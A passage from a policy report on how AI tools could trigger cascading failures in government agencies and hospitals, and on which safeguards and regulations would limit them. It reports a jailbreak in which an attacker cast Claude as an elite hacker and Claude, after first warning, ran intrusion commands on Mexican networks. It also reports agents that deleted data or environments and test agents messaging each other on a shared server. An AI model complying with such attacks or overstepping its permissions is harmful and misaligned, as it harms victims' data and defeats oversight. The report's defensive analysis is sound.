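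Agencies were also unsure about the order. An AI adviser at one agency told The Hill that "nobody has clear answers", even as the agency's leaders told staff to stop using Claude. Officials did not know, for example, whether the order covered contractors who used Claude in their own work.

The order came on a Friday, and by Monday the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services had nevertheless stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The table also draws on reports from FedScoop, PBS, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*.

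| Agency | What it used Claude for | What it did after the order |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | An internal chatbot | Switched to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Programming | Stopped by Monday |
| Health and Human Services | Answering staff questions | Stopped by Monday |
| NASA | Chatbots | Stopped or planned to stop |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting, in a pilot | Stopped or planned to stop |
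| Pentagon | Tools built into military platforms | Had six months to replace them |

The test ended early when a federal court paused the order on 26 March, 27 days after it was issued. GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then returned Anthropic's models to their previous terms.

An agency can replace a chatbot over a weekend, at least if it accepts an older model, but replacing AI that is part of a larger system could take much longer. Lauren Kahn, who studies how people use automated tools, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. She also expects trouble after the switch, because staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. For example, if each model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 summaries, staff might catch 15 of Claude's but only eight of the new model's. The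 number they miss would rise from five to 12, even though the new model is just as accurate.

The known disruption was mainly confusion, abandoned projects and lower quality. That is reassuring, but the departments chose when to switch off each tool, and rival suppliers were working normally. In an unplanned outage, staff would have had no warning. The order also pushed several departments towards OpenAI at once, which made them more likely to lose their AI tools together next time.

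### The theft of Mexican government data

Attackers have also used AI to break into government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) says that in February 2026 the Israeli security startup Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to attack Mexican agencies and steal tax and voter records. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, and asked it to find flaws, write programs to exploit them and find ways to automate the theft. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes the finding that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

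Gambit published its full report in April. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the report draws on forensic material recovered from the attack and describes a single attacker who broke into nine organisations between late December and mid-February. The attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an ageing model that the State Department adopted in March, so restricting only the newest models would not have prevented the attack.

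Mexican authorities denied the breach. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes the denial but still classes the theft as real, based on the report and expert analysis. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which is good evidence that someone misused Claude but does not show how much they stole. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, reports that 150 gigabytes were taken, including 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million records can't each belong to a different living taxpayer.

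Valverde also points to ordinary weaknesses, such as poor management of passwords and other login details. A skilled attacker could probably have exploited these without AI, but AI probably increased how much one person could do in about seven weeks.

### Artex and the CIA breach

Attackers used a more automated tool, Artex, to breach US agencies this autumn. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer for cyberdefence, and criminals and state hackers adapted it for attacks. Artex has no AI model of its own, but it can direct almost any language model through the steps of a break-in. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used it against government agencies, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The engineer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate.

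On 24 November, news broke that hackers had entered a system the CIA uses to analyse public information. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) reported that day that it was unclear who was responsible or how they had got in. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that some people familiar with the matter believed the hackers had used Artex. The breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but it did not put classified material at risk. If all three relied on the same system, as the reports suggest, this was a small common-mode failure.

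*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December officials had become more confident that hackers tied to China were responsible. They also thought it likely that such hackers had used Artex against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country share. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, studied material from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. China routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

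How the hackers got into the CIA's system is still not public. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not patched, so the breach may have been an ordinary failure of maintenance, but that is only an inference. Officials think AI let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That seems plausible, though Chinese hackers were breaking into US agencies long before Artex existed.

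### Repeated errors, ordinary breaches and few cascades

There appears to be no documented case of an AI tool's mistake passing from one agency to another and harming people through both. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal come closest, because wrong decisions about benefits led to lost tax refunds and lasting debts. But most of the damage came from one programme repeating the same error, and Robodebt used no AI. The October incidents in which governments took websites offline and the November failures at the NSA and in air traffic control did not spread through an AI tool.

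The Mexican and American breaches look like ordinary break-ins that AI made faster. One attacker hitting nine victims would be a cascade only if access to one agency had helped the attacker get into the next. Stealing records also spreads failures less than altering them does. If hackers altered entries in the FBI's database, police in any state might arrest the wrong person, but the reports describe no altered records.

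As with hospitals, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, because small errors in government are hard to recognise as a pattern. Robodebt became a scandal after hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money. If an AI tool wrongly cut one in 500 of a million benefit claims, it would harm 2,000 people. If those people were spread across 300 local offices, each office would see fewer than seven cases on average and might treat them as unrelated complaints.

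## Which measures would limit a cascade and what they cost

A hospital or public office can limit a cascade by connecting fewer systems, slowing a failure down, buying from suppliers that don't fail together, or practising working without its computers. A second supplier mainly guards against common-mode failures. The other measures lower R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

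### Fewer links

An AI agent can damage only what its permissions let it change. Suppose an agent that tidies appointment records can write to twelve hospital systems but needs only three. Removing the other nine permissions cuts the number of systems exposed to a bad command or a stolen key by three quarters. The main drawback is the time it takes to work out which three the agent needs. Thapa and colleagues recommend a broader version, "bounded deployment", in which the organisation also isolates the agent, keeps a way to undo its actions and has a person approve the risky ones.

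The evidence for such limits comes mostly from incidents where they were missing. Amazon's Kiro reportedly had wider permissions than expected when it deleted an environment, and LiteLLM's agent platform held a token for each of the company's code projects. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented both incidents or reduced the damage. But nobody appears to have compared similar organisations with and without these limits. Thapa and colleagues base their advice on a review of others' work.

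Human approval takes more staff time. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer spends more than three hours a day on approvals and probably stops reading the requests properly. If only ten of those actions are irreversible, checking just those would take five minutes.

Separate networks limit damage in a similar way. If a hospital keeps its scanners on a different network from its email, a criminal who tricks a receptionist cannot easily reach the scanners. But scans still have to get to doctors' screens, so some link remains, and staff who find it slow may carry files across on a memory stick. There may also be a link that nobody considered. In July, OpenAI meant to keep its test agents apart, but they all used one software server and left messages for each other there.

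### Slower spread

In a staged update, the supplier updates a few computers first, waits, and continues if nothing has gone wrong. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first, it could have stopped at about 85,000. The crashes began almost immediately, so even an hour's pause would probably have been long enough. Staging does little against faults that are slow to appear, such as the defect that remained in Microsoft's gateways for more than three months.

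An automatic cut-off stops a program that crosses a set limit. A coding agent reportedly erased PocketOS's data in nine seconds, too fast for a person to intervene, but a rule against deleting more than 100 records without permission might have stopped it. The rule would have to count records rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole database. Cut-offs also stop legitimate work. If an agent runs 2,000 jobs a month and a cut-off wrongly halts one in 1,000, staff have to restart two jobs a month, which matters little in billing but much more in intensive care. Cut-offs can also fail, as Microsoft's containment system did in November.

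Xing and Lin suggest that an agent in trouble could switch to a simpler, more cautious way of working instead of stopping. They present this as a subject for research and have not tested it.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a program or its data. It helped end Microsoft's outage, but it cannot recover stolen records, undo a dose a patient has already taken or correct a wrong figure that other offices have copied. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw it fixed.

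### Patching at once or testing first

Staged updates and careful tests take time, during which attackers can use the flaw the update fixes. Whether a hospital should wait depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a break-in would cost it £5 million and an outage from a faulty patch would cost £500,000. If ten days of testing lowers the chance of that outage from 2% to 0.5%, testing saves an expected £7,500. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.15 percentage points.

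If attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in each day the hospital waits, a ten-day wait has an expected cost of £50,000, and the hospital should patch at once. If the daily chance is 0.001%, the expected cost is only £500, and the hospital should test the patch first. The two choices have the same expected cost at a daily chance of 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. Managers can seldom estimate the chance that precisely, but if attackers are reported to be using the flaw already, the chance is usually well above that level.

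Hospitals can do better by staggering their patches. If forty hospitals install the same faulty patch on the same night, all forty fail together. If four patch on the first day and the other 36 wait until the second, the delay costs each of the 36 an expected £5,000 even for the dangerous flaw, but saves each of them up to £10,000 if any fault appears on the first day. Every hospital would prefer others to go first, so a supplier or regulator would probably have to set the order.

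A hospital can also disconnect the vulnerable system while it tests the patch, as several governments did with their websites in October. That removes the risk of attack but guarantees an outage. No published study appears to compare patching immediately with testing first in real hospitals.

### A second provider or a practised fallback

A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails, and even a modest correlation between their failures removes much of the benefit. Using two suppliers also requires two contracts, two sets of tests and staff who know both tools. Xing and Lin also count the cost of computing, energy, cooling and maintenance. They propose "adaptive redundancy", which adds checks when the risk is high and drops them when it is low. For example, a hospital might run a second model on patients with chest pain but not on those with sprained ankles.

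In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses an AI triage tool that reads a nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests who should see a doctor first. The tool is unavailable for 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Its cloud provider causes 60% of that downtime, and the tool's own faults cause the rest. The hospital's network is also down for 24 hours a year, during which no outside tool works.

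When nurses lose the triage tool and have not practised triage by hand, one patient every four hours waits dangerously long. With practice, this falls to one every 20 hours. Giving 80 nurses eight hours of drills each per year costs £19,200, at £30 an hour.

| What the hospital buys | Hours a year without any AI tool | Dangerous waits a year | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 | 28 | None |
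| A second provider on the same cloud | 77 | 19 | £100,000 |
| A second provider on a different cloud | 25 | 6 | £120,000 |
| Drills in manual triage | 112 | 6 | £19,200 |
| Drills and a second provider on a different cloud | 25 | 1 | £139,200 |

A second provider on the same cloud is a poor purchase for a hospital because a cloud outage stops both tools. The hospital may not realise that the tools share a cloud, since the companies have different names and neither contract needs to mention it. It would have to ask each company where its tool runs, and ask again every year in case one has moved.

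Drills cost less than a sixth as much as the better second provider and prevent about as many dangerous waits, mainly because they also help when the hospital's own network fails. The second provider would prevent more waits than drills if that network were down for less than about 21 hours a year, or if drills only halved the number of dangerous waits, to 14. A sensible hospital would probably start with drills, which cost about £860 for each dangerous wait they prevent. Adding the second provider afterwards costs about £28,000 for each additional wait prevented.

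Nobody appears to have measured how much drills help in practice. ECU Health kept treating patients through the CrowdStrike outage, but this was partly because the update arrived at midnight. When nurses leave, the hospital loses the practice they gained from drills, and ward staff who cope for a day may be exhausted by the third.

A fallback can even spread the harm, as the use of type O blood did after the 2024 attack on London's laboratories.

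### What the EU's AI Act means by systemic risk

Engineers and financial regulators use "systemic risk" to mean the danger that one failure disables much of a network. The EU's AI Act uses the term for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety or society. The law presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models, partly based on how many businesses use them. Developers of all these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

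A model can be a systemic risk in one of these two senses but not the other. An old, modest model that sorts emergency patients in every hospital in a country could be a systemic risk to the network but not under the Act. A very powerful model that only a few laboratories use could count as a systemic risk under the Act without being one to the network.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act for sometimes treating the capabilities of individual models as the only source of systemic risk. It recommends also assessing risks that arise between models, between models and online platforms, and between models and institutions such as hospitals. The criticism is slightly harsh, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm that can spread through the chain of businesses using a model. But the Act imposes no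 duties on the grounds that several less capable models are likely to fail together.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including emergency triage. They require tools to be robust, and a backup is one way to meet that requirement. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

Finance has the most developed rules on shared suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors named 19 critical technology providers on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The supervisors identified them by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities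 designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Such registers can reveal that hundreds of firms depend on one company, which no single firm could see alone. Hospitals seem to have nothing similar.

The chosen providers face yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors do this work, which is fewer than two per provider. The supervisors started only this year, so it is too early to tell whether their work prevents outages.

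Britain began overseeing its first four critical third-party providers on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). All four companies sell access to AI models, but none is a specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The oversight also covers only their services to finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so a hospital whose systems run in the same data centre benefits only incidentally.

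The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in early December, would let British regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* uses the 2024 attack on Synnovis as its example and puts the company's losses at £32.7 million. A regulator could designate a supplier whose failure would significantly affect the economy or daily life, and would have to consider whether customers could buy the service elsewhere.

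The supplier must also serve the regulated organisation directly. This would cover the maker of a hospital's triage tool, but probably not the AI company whose model the tool uses, unless the toolmaker is itself regulated as a digital or managed service provider. The new power could therefore fail to cover the most widely shared dependency. Further regulations must still set suppliers' exact duties, which worries the industry group techUK, although it welcomes the bill's aims.

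### Reporting an incident

An early report can alert other customers to disconnect or start their downtime procedures, although it cannot prevent the first failure. The EU's NIS2 directive requires the organizations it covers, including hospitals and cloud providers, to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

The British bill would set the same two deadlines, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would also have to tell affected customers, but only after submitting the full report. Customers may wonder whether the warning is a fraud, since it may ask them to change their passwords. The government added a clause in October to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's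 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

These deadlines suit slow attacks better than fast ones. Most of the thefts through Drift happened over ten days in August 2025, so a warning on the second or third day could have protected some customers. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours in March 2026, so a report within 24 hours would have been too late to stop anyone from downloading them. Reports may be more useful afterwards, because they could give investigators the evidence they need to decide whether AI contributed to a failure.

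### The American accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

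The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells such audits and could gain from stricter terms.

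The White House says the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase describes the break-in at Hugging Face well but has little to do with keeping a service running.

### Which rules would have applied

Suppose that an AI company's model fails for two days in December 2026, and that triage tools built on it stop in forty hospitals.

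| Rule | Status | What it would require in this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | The AI company reports the failure if it caused serious harm |
| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Hospitals report a significant disruption; the AI company does so only if it counts as a cloud or similar service |
| EU and UK oversight of suppliers to finance | In force | Nothing, because hospitals are outside its scope |
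| UK network security rules of 2018 | In force | Hospitals report a significant disruption; regulators cannot place duties on the toolmaker |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Nothing yet; later, security duties for the toolmaker if a regulator has designated it |
| US accord | Voluntary | Nothing aimed at outages |

Most of the binding duties in force would apply after the failure. None of these rules clearly requires the AI company to keep its model available to hospitals or requires the hospitals to practise working without it. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses come closest, because they concern the robustness of the triage tool.

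### Where the two sides agree

People who expect AI to cause large cascades and people who doubt it recommend much the same engineering measures. Thapa and colleagues are much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but both want to limit AI tools' permissions and ensure staff can undo the tools' actions.

They also mostly agree that defenders should use AI, though this can conflict with limiting permissions. Britain's October budget included £60 million for Cyber Shield, a plan for AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Agents that repair many systems need permission to change them, so a mistake or a stolen key could do a lot of damage.

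### Slowing deployment

Slowing deployment could give hospitals time to learn to manage without a tool before they come to depend on it. The main objection is that patients would lose any benefits from the tool, even at hospitals that have prepared well. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would make a general delay unnecessary, but AI note-taking has spread quickly.

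Many people on both sides might be satisfied with a narrower rule that would let a hospital install an AI tool for urgent care only after its staff had worked a full shift without it. The hospital in the triage example would lose a few weeks and spend little beyond the £19,200 that it should be spending on drills anyway. Neither this rule nor a general delay in hospitals would slow attackers, because neither would restrict attackers' own use of AI.

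### Restricting models that find flaws

Developers can give defenders access to a new model before releasing it more widely. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts of the order had set the period at 90 days.

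The PHP flaws took 71 days to fix after the first report, so a 30-day head start would have ended before the patch was ready, while a 90-day one would have left almost three weeks to install it. But the researchers who reported the flaws used only models that anyone could buy, and the attacker in Mexico used an ageing one. Restricting access to the newest model can therefore delay only the attacks that need it. It also keeps the model from small defenders, who then depend on their suppliers having access.

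British ministers have been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Opponents say such powers give the government too much discretion. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects on these grounds to a clause added to the bill in October, which Smith says would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

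### Making suppliers liable

The economic argument for liability is that a supplier bears only part of the cost of its own failures. Suppose an outage has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost the supplier £2 million and its customers £60 million. A safeguard that costs £1 million a year would halve that chance. The expected saving would be £3.1 million a year, but only £100,000 of that would go to the supplier, so it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the supplier had to compensate its customers, the safeguard would save it more than it cost.

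The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Martin reports that its member states have until December to adopt rules that extend strict liability to software, including defects caused by missing security updates. Under strict liability, claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The rules compensate people rather than businesses, so a patient injured because of a defective triage tool could claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also allow regulators to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

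Britain has promised only to consult next year on who should bear the cost of breaches. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making software makers liable, arguing that it would stifle innovation. In the United States, similar proposals stalled for years because there was no agreement on how careful a software maker has to be.

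That disagreement is harder to settle now that AI finds flaws so quickly. A company might have been reasonably careful when it released a program in 2020 and still face hundreds of newly discovered flaws in 2026. If the law punishes late patches more reliably than faulty ones, it will encourage suppliers to skip tests, which could cause more outages for their customers. Liability also works poorly when the supplier is a volunteer or a company that has gone out of business, because neither could pay for a hospital's losses.
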